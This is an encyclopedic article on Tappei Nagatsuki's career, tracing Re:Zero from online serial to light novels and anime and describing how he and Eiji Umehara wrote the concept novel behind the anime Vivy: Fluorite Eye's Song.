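# Tappei Nagatsuki: from the web novel Re:Zero to the anime Vivy

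## Writing Re:Zero online and getting it into print

Tappei Nagatsuki (born 1987) is a Japanese novelist known for *Re:Zero − Starting Life in Another World* and *Vivy: Fluorite Eye's Song*. *Re:Zero* is a fantasy series that began in 2012 as a free online serial and is still running. *Vivy* is a 2021 anime television series that Nagatsuki created with the scriptwriter Eiji Umehara at the animation company Wit Studio.

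### Web novels and light novels

A web novel is a novel that its author posts online in instalments, usually free to read. *Re:Zero* began on Shōsetsuka ni Narō ("Let's Become a Novelist"), a Japanese site that readers call Narō for short. Anyone can post fiction there, and writers do their own promotion. Much of what they post is isekai ("other world") fiction, in which an ordinary person lands in a fantasy world. Anime News Network's *What's the Point of Isekai?* (2020) traces most of the isekai stories it discusses to Narō. The site is so closely linked to the genre that "Narō-kei" (Narō-type) has become a marketing label. The official website of the anime *Mushoku Tensei* calls that series the pioneer of Narō-kei light novels, but Morrissy disputes this in *Mushoku Tensei Is Not the Pioneer of Isekai Web Novels, But...* (2021).

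Light novels are illustrated popular fiction, printed in short paperbacks of around 250 pages, with several volumes a year for a series that sells. MF Bunko J, the imprint that publishes *Re:Zero*, belonged to the publisher Media Factory and is now part of the media company Kadokawa. When an imprint takes up a web novel, the author reworks the text with an editor, and an illustrator joins them. The online version of *Re:Zero* continued after the books began, so the story exists in two versions whose wording sometimes differs.

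### The serial and its rivals

Nagatsuki posted the first instalment of *Re:Zero* on 20 April 2012 under the username Nezumi-iro Neko, "mouse-coloured cat". He had already written fan fiction on Narō about *The Familiar of Zero*, a light-novel series that inspired a great deal of fan fiction there in the late 2000s. *Re:Zero* kept the other-world premise but told an original story.

In April 2023, a reader at a talk show asked Nagatsuki about that first year, when *Mushoku Tensei*, *KonoSuba* and *The Rising of the Shield Hero* were also starting online. His reply is in Re:ZERO's *The answers to the questions from Mr. Nagatsuki's talk show* (2023), on the novels' official website. He said that those three and *Re:Zero* were the serials people talked about whenever a new episode appeared, and that the four authors competed by updating every day. They also set up a chat room and talked in it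 almost daily, and there he learned that the other three were writing without any thought of books. He had been writing *Re:Zero* to get it into print, because he expected publishers to start printing web novels, though he added that he also wrote because he wanted to.

This is one participant's memory, eleven years later, of what three other people wanted. It is compatible with what Aneko Yusagi, who wrote *Shield Hero*, recalls in One Peace Books' *An interview with Aneko Yusagi*. Yusagi expected the idea to be too niche to attract much attention; the publisher adds that the online posts drew millions of views before the book came out. *Mushoku Tensei* became one of the most popular novels ever to run on Narō, according to Morrissy's (2021) interview with its author, Rifujin na Magonote. All four serials ended up in print, so the ambition can't have decided whether a serial was published.

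### Return by Death

The hero of *Re:Zero* is Subaru Natsuki, a teenage shut-in who is walking home from a convenience store when he finds himself in another world. He tries to help Emilia, a half-elf he has just met, and dies in the attempt. Then he wakes up some hours earlier. This is Return by Death: each time Subaru dies, he goes back to an earlier moment, and he alone remembers what happened. The power doesn't make him any stronger. It lets him learn what went wrong and try again, at the price of the pain of every death and of friendships that only he can recall. On a site where readers can search for tags such as "strongest protagonist", that was an unusual hero. Emilia turns out to be a candidate for the throne of the kingdom of Lugunica, and Subaru's efforts to protect and support her hold the arcs together. ("Arc" is the usual English word for the long numbered parts of the story,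 although some translations have "chapter".)

Nagatsuki has to decide which loops to write out. He keeps a private count of the deaths but does not describe every one. In Re:ZERO's *Q&A Session Published!* (2024), he said the many loops that arc 8 skips wouldn't have been interesting to write about.

### A fixed ending and an open middle

"I decide on the head and the tail before I start writing", Nagatsuki said in Re:ZERO's *Q&A Session Published!* (2025). He has a rough idea of the route as well, but the cast grows as he writes and Subaru's path shifts with it, while the general ending stays where it was. He has a plot, he said at the same event, but keeps no track of it outside his head. (The English is by the publisher's editorial staff, who stopped translating these sessions in 2026, partly over doubts about their own accuracy, so the exact wording deserves only moderate trust.)

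In April 2026, somebody asked Nagatsuki which arcs had changed most from his original plan. He went through nearly all of them in Re:ZERO's Japanese-language *質問&回答公開!* (2026), and his answer showed how much the middle of the story had changed. The table lists his remarks alongside the printed volumes.

| Arc | Volumes | Published | Compared with the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | January 2014 | no remark |
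| 2 | 2–3 | February–March 2014 | the whole arc was an addition |
| 3 | 4–9 | June 2014–September 2016 | Wilhelm and the White Whale were new |
| 4 | 10–15 | October 2016–December 2017 | the pairing of Meili and Elsa was probably new |
| 5 | 16–20 | March 2018–June 2019 | as planned |
| 6 | 21–25 | September 2019–December 2020 | he forgot the plan during a long stop |
| 7 and 8 | 26–38 | March 2021–June 2024 | set in a country he had not meant to visit |
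| 9 | 39–43 | September 2024–December 2025 | various changes |
| 10 | 44 onwards | since March 2026 | no remark |

Arcs 2, 7 and 8 alone fill 15 of the 46 volumes published so far, so about a third of the printed story either belongs to an arc Nagatsuki had not planned or takes place in a country he had not planned to include.

Nagatsuki improvised Arc 2, in which Subaru works as a butler in a mansion alongside the twin maids Ram and Rem. Rem is now prominent enough to appear with Subaru on the first poster for the anime's fifth season.

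Wilhelm, an old swordsman, and the White Whale, the monster he helps to hunt, were not part of Nagatsuki's plan for arc 3. He described them as having come up while he was writing, using a verb that means "to sprout". Three of the six side-story volumes now have Wilhelm's nickname, the Sword Devil, in their titles. When a reader asked in 2025 which character he most looked forward to writing next, Nagatsuki named Wilhelm and two other members of Wilhelm's family.

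Readers could also influence the story while Nagatsuki was still posting it online. The first fan art he received was of Petelgeuse, the villain of arc 3. He was so pleased that he gave Petelgeuse more appearances, and Subaru died two extra times as a result. Nagatsuki still looks for readers' reactions. When asked in 2023 what motivates him to write, he said that he searches for his own name online.

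Nagatsuki tends to reuse characters once he has created them. In 2023 he said of a minor figure, "As long as I put it out there, I will use it!" He had not planned for Haribel, a fighter who appears in arc 8, either, and said in 2024 that he supposed he would now have to use him.

Nagatsuki says the ending is settled, but nobody can check this until he publishes it. The best evidence so far is a secret about Aldebaran, a masked knight usually known as Al, which Nagatsuki says he held back for 14 years and revealed in arc 9. He posted the instalment online just before a signing event and then watched readers arrive speechless. Even so, this is his own account of what he knew in 2012. He also invented some of the big turns later. Petra, a village girl who later becomes a maid, is the first to recognise Return by Death, and he said in 2025 that he had not decided this when she first appeared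 ("Not at all!").

It is hard to keep secrets from the readers of a serial. In 2023 Nagatsuki pointed out that one person thinks up a mystery while many readers pool what they know to solve it. He doesn't mind if they guess most of the foreshadowing, but he wants almost nobody to work out anything central to the story before he writes it.

### The long delay in arc 6

By his own account, keeping the plot in his head failed him once. In 2023 he said he regretted that arc 6 had taken four of the serial's first ten years, longer than any other arc. He said it took so long because he was working on an anime and other jobs at the time, and because some of the serial's stories hadn't yet become books. With two versions running at once, the imprint had a backlog of finished arcs to print, and each volume needed work from him.

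In 2026 he described the same period as a five-year stop, during which he forgot what he had planned to write. If the four years cover the whole arc, the figures conflict, because a halt within the arc can't have lasted longer than the arc itself. Both were offhand remarks to an audience, and he gave no dates, so it's hard to be more precise than "four or five years".

Nagatsuki said in 2023 that the ending of arc 6 came out a lot better than the one he first envisioned. He was especially happy with the part about Meili, a young assassin who got a bigger role than he had planned. The hero, Subaru, had grown a great deal in arcs 4 and 5, so Nagatsuki set out to break him in arc 6, and Subaru dies more often there than in any other arc.

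### From the website to MF Bunko J

Masahito Ikemoto, an editor at MF Bunko J, noticed the serial in April 2013, a year after it started, when it began appearing in his Twitter feed. He found Return by Death a bleak and surprising twist on fantasy, and set to work with Nagatsuki on a printed version.

Nagatsuki may have been aiming for a book from the start, but the manuscript he submitted for the first volume ran to more than 1,000 pages, about four times the length of a normal light novel. Ikemoto had to edit it heavily. Nagatsuki also wanted to explain the world early, while Ikemoto argued that readers had to care about the characters first. Ikemoto's view prevailed, and much of the history and lore does not appear until arc 3.

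Volume 1 came out on 24 January 2014 and the next two followed at monthly intervals, completing arc 2 by late March. Arc 3 then took six volumes and more than two years.

Nagatsuki also revised individual sentences for print. One of the passages he remembers best is a line from arc 3 whose original wording survives only online: "Subaru realized that making up with Emilia was a mistake." Subaru has honestly thought about his behaviour and made peace with her, and still fails. *Re:Zero* is written in the third person, but the narrator's tone changes with whichever character is at the centre, so this flat statement conveys Subaru's own despair.

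### Shinichirou Otsuka's drawings

The illustrator, Shinichirou Otsuka, came from the video game industry. He read the web novel and sent Ikemoto trial designs for the main characters, not all of which were accepted. His first Subaru looked like a delinquent, and Ikemoto asked for a friendlier face so that readers would sympathize with the character in emotional scenes. Emilia's design was very plain at first and became more detailed.

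Nagatsuki doesn't picture his characters when he writes. He gives Otsuka a written description and learns what the character looks like from Otsuka's drawing. By 2023, after nine years of working this way, he rarely asked for changes, and those were to ornaments or other small items. Otsuka likes to design characters in groups. He drew the Nine Divine Generals of the Vollachian Empire, the setting of arcs 7 and 8, all at once for a side-story volume, though not all of them appear in it. The group came to eleven characters, including one replacement and one hanger-on. Arc 7 introduced so many characters that Otsuka designed about 30 new ones in roughly two years.

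Otsuka also draws unrequested figures in the margins, and some of them have entered the story. The Shudrak, a people in arc 7, began as characters he drew without instructions. Nagatsuki didn't want to waste them, so every one of the Shudrak has a name.

### The series at the end of 2026

*Re:Zero* had a million copies in print by June 2016, two and a half years after volume 1, and more than two million by that September. The first season of the anime ran from April to September that year, which probably explains much of the increase. The total passed 11 million in January 2022. By November 2026 it was more than 16 million worldwide, including e-books, according to *TVアニメ『Re:ゼロから始める異世界生活』第5期の製作が決定！* (なごみ, 2026), published the day Kadokawa announced the fifth anime season. Such publishers' totals generally count copies issued, which for paper books is more than the number sold.

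Volume 46 of the main story appeared on 25 September 2026, and volume 47 is due on 25 December. The series also includes six side-story volumes and fourteen short-story collections. Nagatsuki is now writing arc 10. According to a January 2026 Anime Corner headline, he considers the "second half" to be starting "in earnest" with this arc.

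## Helping to adapt Re:Zero and writing for other anime

When a studio turns a novel into an anime, the novelist is credited as "original creator", whether they do a great deal of work on it or almost none. Another writer plans what happens in each episode and oversees the scripts, a job called series composition. The scriptwriters discuss their drafts with the director and producers at regular meetings, and storyboards, voice recordings and animation follow. The novelist can comment on drafts, answer questions about the story and sit in on the recordings, but other people run the production.

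The studio White Fox makes the *Re:Zero* anime, and Masahiro Yokotani has done the series composition from the start. Production began after October 2014, when five volumes were in print. Yokotani had read only the first volume when he took the job, and the violence from volume 3 onwards surprised him. He gave the most violent parts of the season's second half to his fellow scriptwriters, Yoshiko Nakamura and Eiji Umehara, who later brought Nagatsuki into *Vivy*.

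### Nagatsuki's part in the production

Nagatsuki went to the script meetings, and when the writers had trouble with a scene he sometimes wrote lines for them to work from. He also had to explain the story's world to the staff before he had finished inventing it. In the 2023 talk-show answers on Re:ZERO's website, he recalled that around 2015 the staff asked about the background and the later story so that they could get the characters' thoughts and expressions right. He roughly settled the major cities, the beliefs and the important people, and the cities went onto a map that appears in a book in episode 6.

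A reader at the 2023 talk show had deciphered the map's invented letters and found place names that appeared in the novels only after the broadcast. One of them is Chaosflame, a city in the Vollachian Empire, so Nagatsuki had named at least one place in that country years before he sent Subaru there.

He also had a say in the casting. He listened to the audition tapes, and he and the staff all agreed that Yusuke Kobayashi should play Subaru. Kobayashi's reading of the quarrel between Subaru and Emilia in arc 3 impressed him most, because it caught how scrappy Subaru is. The scriptwriters Nakamura and Umehara both had to rewrite scenes in which Subaru came across as cool rather than scrappy.

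Nagatsuki still attends the recordings and brings snacks every week. In the April 2026 answers on Re:ZERO's website, he said he mostly sits in a corner and listens, since he has almost nothing to say about the acting. He thinks he knows the whole work best, but that each actor has spent longer, and gone deeper, with a single character than he has. He particularly likes ad-libs because they aren't in his text, so they show him how an actor understands the part. His example from season 3, in the 2025 answers on the same site, is the cry Akira Ishida improvised when his character, the villain Regulus, falls into a canal.

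Nagatsuki believes he told Tomokazu Seki, who plays Al, the secret of Al's identity, which the novels didn't reveal until arc 9. He also told Yuichi Nakamura some things about Reinhard, the knight Nakamura plays, because he worried that it might cause problems if Nakamura didn't know. If Seki ever says when he heard the secret, that will be some outside evidence of how early Nagatsuki had decided on it.

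Nagatsuki has much less influence over what gets made. He has said at three talk shows in a row that he would like to see the side stories animated. In 2024 he admitted this isn't easy to arrange, and suggested that the subject might come up in meetings if enough fans asked.

### The seasons so far

The first season started on 4 April 2016 with a double-length episode. It ran for 25 episodes, more than the staff had first intended. They used part of the extra time to extend the battle with the White Whale from two episodes to three.

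| Season | Broadcast | Episodes | Director | Arcs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April–September 2016 | 25 | Masaharu Watanabe | 1–3 |
| 2 | July–September 2020 and January–March 2021 | 25 | Masaharu Watanabe | 4 |
| 3 | October–November 2024 and February–March 2025 | 16 | Masahiro Shinohara | 5 |
| 4 | April–June and August–September 2026 | 19 | Masahiro Shinohara | 6 |

Two shorter films, *Memory Snow* (2018) and *The Frozen Bond* (2019), played in Japanese cinemas between the first two seasons. The pandemic delayed season 2 by three months. Kadokawa announced the fifth season on 14 November 2026, at an event for the anime's tenth anniversary. The season will adapt arc 7. In a comment reported by なごみ, Nagatsuki rated the difficulty of Subaru's path through that arc as "inferno".

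### Fidelity or what works on screen

The four seasons of Re:Zero cover 25 volumes in 85 episodes, roughly three and a half episodes per volume. Most episodes run for less than half an hour, so the anime has to leave out a lot of the text. Nagatsuki can argue for keeping each line or help choose what to cut.

In an interview with the website Mipon about *Vivy*, Umehara recalled that Nagatsuki contributed more than anyone to the *Re:Zero* script meetings and helped choose what to cut. Most authors ask the writers to be faithful to the novel, he said, but Nagatsuki would say "Let's cut out this part" when a passage wasn't visually interesting. Nagatsuki had just said in the same interview that he "hadn't really been all that involved with anime production". Umehara may have been generous, since he was praising a friend while they promoted a show they had made together. Nagatsuki was explaining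 why he had relied on Umehara's experience for *Vivy*, and was probably being modest. Both accounts could still be true, because Nagatsuki had never been responsible for the *Re:Zero* scripts.

Nagatsuki's later statements are closer to Umehara's version. In the 2024 answers on Re:ZERO's website, he said that he regards the anime as the work of the director and staff, and that he follows their rules on how to stage a scene or treat a line. He speaks up when something might depart from the meaning he intended, and otherwise tries not to interfere. The first episode shows Felt, a young thief who becomes one of the candidates for the throne, before most of the other characters. When a reader asked whether he had requested this, he said no, and guessed that the staff had picked her because she matters later.

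The anime staff have also given him an idea for the books. The video announcing season 3 showed a church-like building with a mural of Subaru and Emilia. When asked in 2024 whether the building would ever appear in the novels, Nagatsuki wondered where it was, then said he would like to use it, perhaps in the final arc.

Narration loses the most in the adaptation. In 2023 a reader asked whether the anime could include Nagatsuki's narration directly, as the anime of the *Monogatari* novels does. Some of Nagatsuki's favourite sentences are in the narration, and he sometimes asks at script meetings for parts of it to be included, but important lines of dialogue take priority.

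The anime can show a room or a fight instead of describing it, but narration that carries Subaru's own judgements is harder to replace. One example is the line from arc 3 about making up with Emilia, which nobody says aloud. To keep it, the anime would need a voice-over or a new line of dialogue, which would leave less time for the existing dialogue. Otherwise, the actor and the animators have to suggest the thought without words.

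Kiritaka, a rich merchant's heir in season 3, is hopelessly obsessed with the singer Liliana, and much of what he says and does in the book is funny. The anime didn't have time for most of this comedy, and Nagatsuki remarked in 2025 that Kiritaka therefore comes across there as a gentleman.

### Wilhelm's last line

In the novel, the old swordsman Wilhelm has a line about Subaru at the end of arc 5. The anime leaves it out of the end of season 3. In April 2026 a reader asked why, and Nagatsuki replied that he had dropped it because everyone misunderstood it.

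Arc 9 shows what Wilhelm meant by the line. Nagatsuki had assumed that readers of arc 5 already understood it, but he discovered that many didn't and had long thought of Wilhelm as a hopeless old man. He expected the meaning to be even harder to get across in an anime, where including the line would only have misled more people.

The wait for arc 9 would have made this worse. Readers of the books can now go straight on to it, but season 3 ended in March 2025 and season 5 will only reach arc 7, so viewers could have spent years disliking Wilhelm for something he hadn't meant. If the anime does reach arc 9, though, the staff will have to restore the cut line somehow or do without the moment when its meaning becomes clear.

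Nagatsuki gave up his own wording here to protect its meaning, which is consistent with what he had said in 2024. A scriptwriter could hardly have made this choice alone, because it depended on knowing both what arc 9 would explain and how readers had interpreted arc 5.

Nagatsuki's involvement doesn't make him mainly responsible for the anime's success. In Sakuga Blog's *Re:Zero Production Journal* (2020), a critic complains that Subaru was often too abrasive and that the story punished him at the expense of the other characters, but still found all the big emotional scenes in season 1 moving and credits Watanabe and his team for that. This is one viewer's opinion, but the critic distinguishes the novelist's plot from what the staff made of it, much as Nagatsuki does.

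His formal role has grown since then. Anime News Network's user-edited credits page, *Tappei NAGATSUKI*, lists him as scenario supervisor from season 3 onwards. (The site counts half-seasons separately, so its "TV 4" is the first half of season 3.) The page also credits him with song lyrics for that season's 90-minute opening episode and with the scenario of *Memory Snow*.

### Series composition on Warlords of Sigrdrifa

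Series composition is a different job for an original anime than for an adaptation. On *Re:Zero*, Yokotani and his colleagues had to compress dense novels without losing what mattered, and Nakamura remembers composition notes that "went on for pages". An original anime has no book to divide up, so the writers must also invent the events and fit them to a fixed number of episodes.

Nagatsuki worked on *Warlords of Sigrdrifa*, a 2020 A-1 Pictures series about girls who fly fighter planes, directed by Hirotaka Tokuda. Aniplex announced it that March. According to *Re:Zero Writer Tappei Nagatsuki, Nanoha ViVid Artist Takuya Fujima* (Loo, 2020), Nagatsuki was supervising and writing the scripts, Fujima was drafting the characters, and Takaaki Suzuki was handling the world-building and research. Suzuki had done similar work on the military anime *Strike Witches* and *Girls und Panzer*.

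This reversed Nagatsuki's position on *Re:Zero*, where he supplied the world and others wrote the scripts. Suzuki had begun the world-building after Aniplex offered him a project about the skies, and that work became the basis of the series. At the announcement, Nagatsuki said he had always dreamed of seeing his creations adapted into anime, and was now making up a story specifically for one. He added that he liked strong girls, and men who love strong girls.

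Anime News Network credits him with all twelve scripts. He also wrote prose fiction for the project, *Rusalka* and *Sakura*, both published in 2020.

### Suicide Squad Isekai and the games

*Suicide Squad Isekai* (2024) sends a team of DC Comics villains into a fantasy world. Nagatsuki wrote it with Umehara at Wit Studio, which also made *Vivy*, and Eri Osada directed. He was used to writing isekai, but this time the main characters were somebody else's and had decades of history, and he had to find a new plot for them.

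Anime News Network credits him with series composition and the scripts of all ten episodes, but he may not have written every script himself. The same page credits him with all thirteen *Vivy* scripts, although he has said that Umehara wrote episodes 5 and 6, so it evidently doesn't show how two writers divided the work.

Nagatsuki has also supervised the stories of *Re:Zero* games, including *The Prophecy of the Throne* (2021) and the mobile game *Witch's Re:surrection* (2024–2025). In *Re:ZERO Creator Tappei Nagatsuki and Illustrator Shinichirou Otsuka*, Morrissy (2020) interviewed him about *The Prophecy of the Throne* before its Western release.

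### Which scripts came first

In *Vivy*'s *Racing toward the Same Goal with the Production Staff*, an interview from just after the broadcast, Nagatsuki says that he had "never done any series composition work" on a television anime "at the time", so the screenwriting was trial and error. He therefore seems not to have learned series composition on *Sigrdrifa* first, although it reached television in 2020 and *Vivy* in 2021.

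The dates are consistent with this. In Vivy's *Writing a novel as the original concept for the anime*, Umehara says the project began at the end of 2016 and he and Nagatsuki worked on the novel from 2017 until the second half of 2018. The scripts came after the novel. Suzuki's work on *Sigrdrifa* began just after *High School Fleet*, a 2016 series, but Loo gives no date for Nagatsuki's scripts.

If Nagatsuki meant the time when he and Umehara started the *Vivy* scripts, he can't have begun the series composition for *Sigrdrifa* before late 2018. That would have left about two years at most to plan, write and animate twelve episodes, which is tight but possible if Suzuki's world was ready. Nagatsuki may instead have meant the end of 2016, when the *Vivy* project began, in which case he could have started on *Sigrdrifa* while he and Umehara were still writing the novel.

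## Starting Vivy with a novel instead of a script

Nagatsuki knew Eiji Umehara's writing before he met him. He had just finished *Chaos;Child*, a visual novel (a game that consists mostly of reading), and liked it so much that he looked up the head writer's name in the credits. He told Mipon that the next day he was at a meeting about the scripts for the second half of *Re:Zero*'s first season. Yokotani wanted to add another writer, somebody suggested Umehara, and Nagatsuki said they should definitely ask him. When the two met, Nagatsuki began by telling him that the game's writing was "purely devilish".

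Umehara and Nagatsuki were close in age and got on well. Umehara enjoyed the *Re:Zero* meetings and learned a lot from them about turning a novel into a television series. Afterward, he thought it would be fun to make something with Nagatsuki.

### The invitation from Wit Studio

The opportunity came from George Wada, the head of Wit Studio. According to Keio University's alumni interview *George Wada* (2024), he worked at an IT company before joining the animation company Production I.G in 2005, and he founded Wit in 2012. He has never drawn manga, and thinks his job is to gather the money and people that creators need. Umehara joined Production I.G at about the same time as Wada, and the two kept working together after Wada founded Wit.

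In a roundtable on the official *Vivy* website, Wada recalls asking Umehara whether he wanted to make an original anime with him. During their discussions, Umehara suggested bringing in Nagatsuki. This was at the end of 2016, a few months after the first season of *Re:Zero* finished.

Nagatsuki relied on Umehara's experience, but Umehara had never done the series composition for a television anime either. He says this is why he wanted to reuse techniques that had worked on earlier projects.

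### The story

Vivy is the first autonomous humanoid AI, and she sings at a theme park called NiaLand. Every AI in her world has a single mission that it puts before everything else, and hers is to make everyone happy with her singing. One day an AI named Matsumoto tells her that he has come from 100 years in the future, where AIs and humans are at war. He knows which events, called Singularity Points in the series, led to the war, and he needs Vivy's help to change history at each one. The first two are 15 years apart, and Vivy goes back to singing in between. For most of the story only Matsumoto has travelled through time, so Vivy has to wait for each point to arrive.

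### Who thought of what

Umehara told Mipon that Nagatsuki suggested a story about time travel and rewriting history. In the roundtable, Wada said the project took a giant step forward when Nagatsuki made time central to it. Nagatsuki joked that time travel probably got in because he had joined.

Nagatsuki said he and Umehara were fascinated that an AI can last so much longer than a human, so they wanted to write about time. They then decided that Vivy would discover a difference between what happened and what history records, and would have to make a choice as an AI. After that, he said, the other ideas came quickly.

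The interviews differ on who came up with the themes of AI and singing. In the roundtable, Nagatsuki says Umehara already had both themes when he asked him to join. In the Mipon interview, Umehara says the producer suggested AI and music from the beginning, and Nagatsuki says Wada had the idea for the story.

These accounts may not conflict, since Nagatsuki was describing what Umehara brought to him, and Umehara could have got it from Wada. Wada is the more likely source, because Umehara credited him despite having the most to gain from the roundtable version. In the roundtable, though, Wada mentions only the invitation and doesn't claim the idea.

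Umehara invented Toak, the human organization that fights AI in the series, and named it with the initials of "Tree of All Knowledge", after the tree in the Garden of Eden. He also wanted the science fiction to serve the drama, so the two writers cut whatever would have made the plot too complicated for a wide audience. Nagatsuki wanted to cram everything he had ever wanted to try with AI into the episodes.

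Neither of them originally had a very musical series in mind. Nagatsuki told Mipon that they had planned a singing scene near the end and meant to keep the music and the story more or less separate.

### Giving the staff something to read

Without a book to read, the director, designers and animators of an original anime may each imagine something different. Morrissy, in *Exploring the "Concept" Novel of Vivy -Fluorite Eye's Song-*, points out that even with a good idea and the money for it, somebody still has to get the idea across to the staff. Umehara said in the roundtable that even the creative team can find it hard to picture the project as a whole.

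Umehara's solution was for him and Nagatsuki to write the whole story as a concept novel first, then use it as raw material for the scripts. *Re:Zero* had given Nagatsuki plenty of experience in rearranging a story for a new medium, and Umehara wanted *Vivy* to start as a novel too. Nagatsuki was used to anime adapting existing novels, so he was surprised to be asked to write one as the concept for an anime. But he thought this new approach could be really interesting.

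Starting with a novel also let both of them do the kind of writing they knew best and have the plot in place before anyone wrote a script.

### How they wrote it

Nagatsuki and Umehara first held many meetings and drew up an episode-by-episode chart of the whole series. They planned the show as a complete story for a single cour, a three-month broadcast block.

Planning mattered more than usual because the story involves time travel. Nagatsuki told Mipon that in a time-travel story "one story becomes two". The writer has to work out a flawed timeline, a corrected one, and how they differ. In *Vivy* the changes also build up. In the publisher's summary of *VIVY Prototype 2* (2021), the second volume of Nagatsuki and Umehara's novel as it was later published, Vivy reaches her next Singularity Point and finds AI far more advanced than in the original history. The writers therefore couldn't plan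 that part without knowing what the earlier changes had done.

With the chart finished, Nagatsuki and Umehara divided up the episodes and started writing. The novel had four volumes, one for each major part of the story, and according to Morrissy they alternated volumes. Umehara may well have drafted the second, since it covers the same events as episodes 5 and 6, whose scripts he later wrote. That would leave the first and third to Nagatsuki, but this is a guess. Who drafted which volume matters less because each then reworked the other's draft, and both names are on every volume.

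The writers had a rough idea of how much screen time each part would get, but they set no limit on the length of the prose. The first volume covers the events of four half-hour episodes, while the second has 336 pages for what became two. The series averages about three and a quarter episodes per volume, almost the same as the *Re:Zero* anime. The writers therefore still had to cut down a novel, although this time they were free to change anything they liked.

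### What the novel cost and what it gained

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| End of 2016 | The project begins |
| 2017 | Nagatsuki and Umehara start the novel; Aniplex joins as the first draft nears completion |
| Second half of 2018 | They finish the novel |
| 15 January 2021 | Wit Studio announces *Vivy* |
| 3 April 2021 | The first two episodes air together |
| 30 April 2021 | The first volume of the novel goes on sale |
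| 19 June 2021 | The last episode airs |

The first draft was nearly complete in 2017, but the writers didn't finish until the second half of 2018, so they must have spent at least six months completing and revising it.

Umehara said in the roundtable that the method takes "a tremendous amount of time" and that he wouldn't recommend it to everyone. In the later interview on Vivy's website, he joked about the trouble they had gone to in writing a novel just so that it could become an anime, and Nagatsuki agreed with him. (Nagatsuki also said there that he wouldn't recommend a method to anyone because it took so long, but he was talking about writing an audio drama to go with a character's song.)

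Wada told Keio University that Wit takes about nine months to make a half-hour programme, including two for the script. Nagatsuki and Umehara probably spent one to two years on the novel before they could start the scripts. That is still less than half of the four and a half years that Umehara counts from the start of the project to the end of the broadcast.

One benefit of the novel came before it was finished. Wada took the project to Aniplex, which agreed to join and went on to produce the anime with Wit. Yuma Takahashi, the producer Aniplex assigned, had never before had a novel to read ahead of the meetings for an original anime. He could easily picture the scenes as he read, and he thought a story about several characters pursuing their missions would suit television. Aniplex might have joined on the basis of a short proposal, but the novel let Takahashi judge the story itself.

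The novel was also useful to the artists. The story jumps between periods, and the director, Shinpei Ezaki, was particular about showing this in the background art. Wada said that they could link the art to the story because they had an overview of the whole series from the beginning. An ordinary outline might have listed when each episode took place, but it would have given them much less to draw from.

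It's harder to say how closely the novel guided the rest of the production. Umehara called it a guide for the staff, but Nagatsuki stressed that it was only the initial concept, and that they made big changes once they began meeting with the director and producer. The characters' personalities, the events and the route to the ending all changed. The novel seems to have given everyone a common starting point that they could argue about and change.

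Morrissy, who compared the first two volumes with the anime, thinks the approach worked and wishes more anime had this kind of relationship with their source material. But Morrissy thinks it was only possible because nobody expected the anime to be faithful to the novel and because the same two people wrote the novel and the scripts. Few productions could copy those conditions, even if they had the time. Most of the other praise for the method comes from people who were promoting the series.

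### Disagreements between the writers

Nagatsuki and Umehara told Mipon that they often disagreed but never fought. Usually one of them would ask, "OK, but what if we wrote it this way instead?" If they got stuck, they stopped for the day and returned to the question the following week. Nagatsuki thought this was quite uncommon, and that two creators working together are usually prone to heated arguments.

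They could wait a week because nobody was animating the story yet. Umehara remembers "really heated discussions" at the later script meetings, but more people took part in those.

### Publication as Vivy Prototype

Wit Studio announced the anime with a short video and a picture, as Loo reported in *Re:ZERO Creator, Scriptwriter Pen WIT Studio's April TV Anime Vivy*. The public learned about the novel from the roundtable, in which Umehara said it would come out in time. Morrissy's *Vivy -Fluorite Eye's Song- Writers Share the Anime's Unique Creation Story* gave its title as *Vivy Prototype* and its release date as 30 April 2021.

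Mag Garden published all four volumes within about three months, with illustrations by loundraw, who also drew the anime's original character designs. The National Diet Library's catalogue dates Nagatsuki and Umehara's *VIVY Prototype 4* (2021) to August, although it seems to have gone on sale on 30 July. The date printed in a Japanese book is often a little later than the day it goes on sale. The fourth volume has 388 pages, even more than the second. Anime News Network's *Vivy Prototype (light novel)* lists an English edition, which Seven Seas Entertainment released between October 2022 and June 2023.

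Another advantage Umehara had seen in the method was that the staff would have a story to work from, but viewers wouldn't know what was going to happen. Publishing the novel earlier could have spoiled the surprise, even with all the changes. The first volume came out 13 days after the anime had finished the same part of the story, and the last came out after the final episode.

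## Turning the Vivy novel into thirteen episodes

The concept novel gave Nagatsuki and Umehara a complete story, but they now had to fit it into half-hour episodes, with a director and producers who had ideas of their own. In an interview on the official *Vivy* website, published just after the broadcast, they went through the main script decisions in story order. The finished series runs like this:

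| Episodes | Years into the story | Vivy's task |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0 | Save Aikawa, a politician, from assassination |
| 3–4 | 15 | Stop the space hotel Sunrise from crashing to Earth |
| 5–6 | 20 | Shut down Metal Float, a factory island with no human staff |
| 7–9 | 60 | Prevent the suicide of Ophelia, another singing AI |
| 10 | 60 onwards | Write a song |
| 11–13 | 100 | End the war between AIs and humans |

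### An opening that needed an hour

The writers planned twelve episodes. The first had to introduce Vivy's mission, Matsumoto and the plan to prevent the war, and end with a plane crash. One of the passengers is Momoka, a girl who is Vivy's only real fan and gave her that name (on stage she is called Diva). Vivy knows the plane will explode, but Matsumoto stops her from saving Momoka because that would change history more than his plan requires. Nagatsuki and Umehara were confident that anyone who reached this scene would keep watching, but they couldn't get to it in one episode, however they arranged the material.

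They considered opening with Vivy in the middle of an action scene and leaving the explanations for episode 2. That would have left no room for her friendship with Momoka, without which the crash would have lost its impact. Instead they asked for a thirteenth episode and joined the first two into a one-hour opening. Nagatsuki told Mipon that they "begged the producer" for it, and he credits Takahashi with negotiating the double broadcast, which let all thirteen episodes fit into twelve weekly slots.

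Nagatsuki thinks the long opening is a large part of why so many people watched the show. Nobody can check that, but it did let viewers see the series' first big loss on the first night instead of a week later.

### Asimov's laws and the mission

AIs in *Vivy* have one purpose each because they are bad at multitasking, according to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Vivy*. In the novel they also obey the laws of robotics that Isaac Asimov devised for his science fiction. Morrissy lists the three laws as they apply to Vivy:

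1. A robot may not injure a human being.
2. It must obey its owner, unless that would break the first law.
3. It must protect itself, unless that would break either of the other two.

A "Zeroth Law" also requires a robot to act in the interests of humanity as a whole. The mission works alongside these laws.

The Zeroth Law explains much of what Matsumoto does in the novel. He knows about the coming war, so he is prepared to incapacitate people who get in the way, and he lets Momoka die rather than risk a worse future for everyone. The anime never mentions the laws, so Vivy's mission alone has to explain her behaviour. She gives it as her reason even when her actions seem to make no sense.

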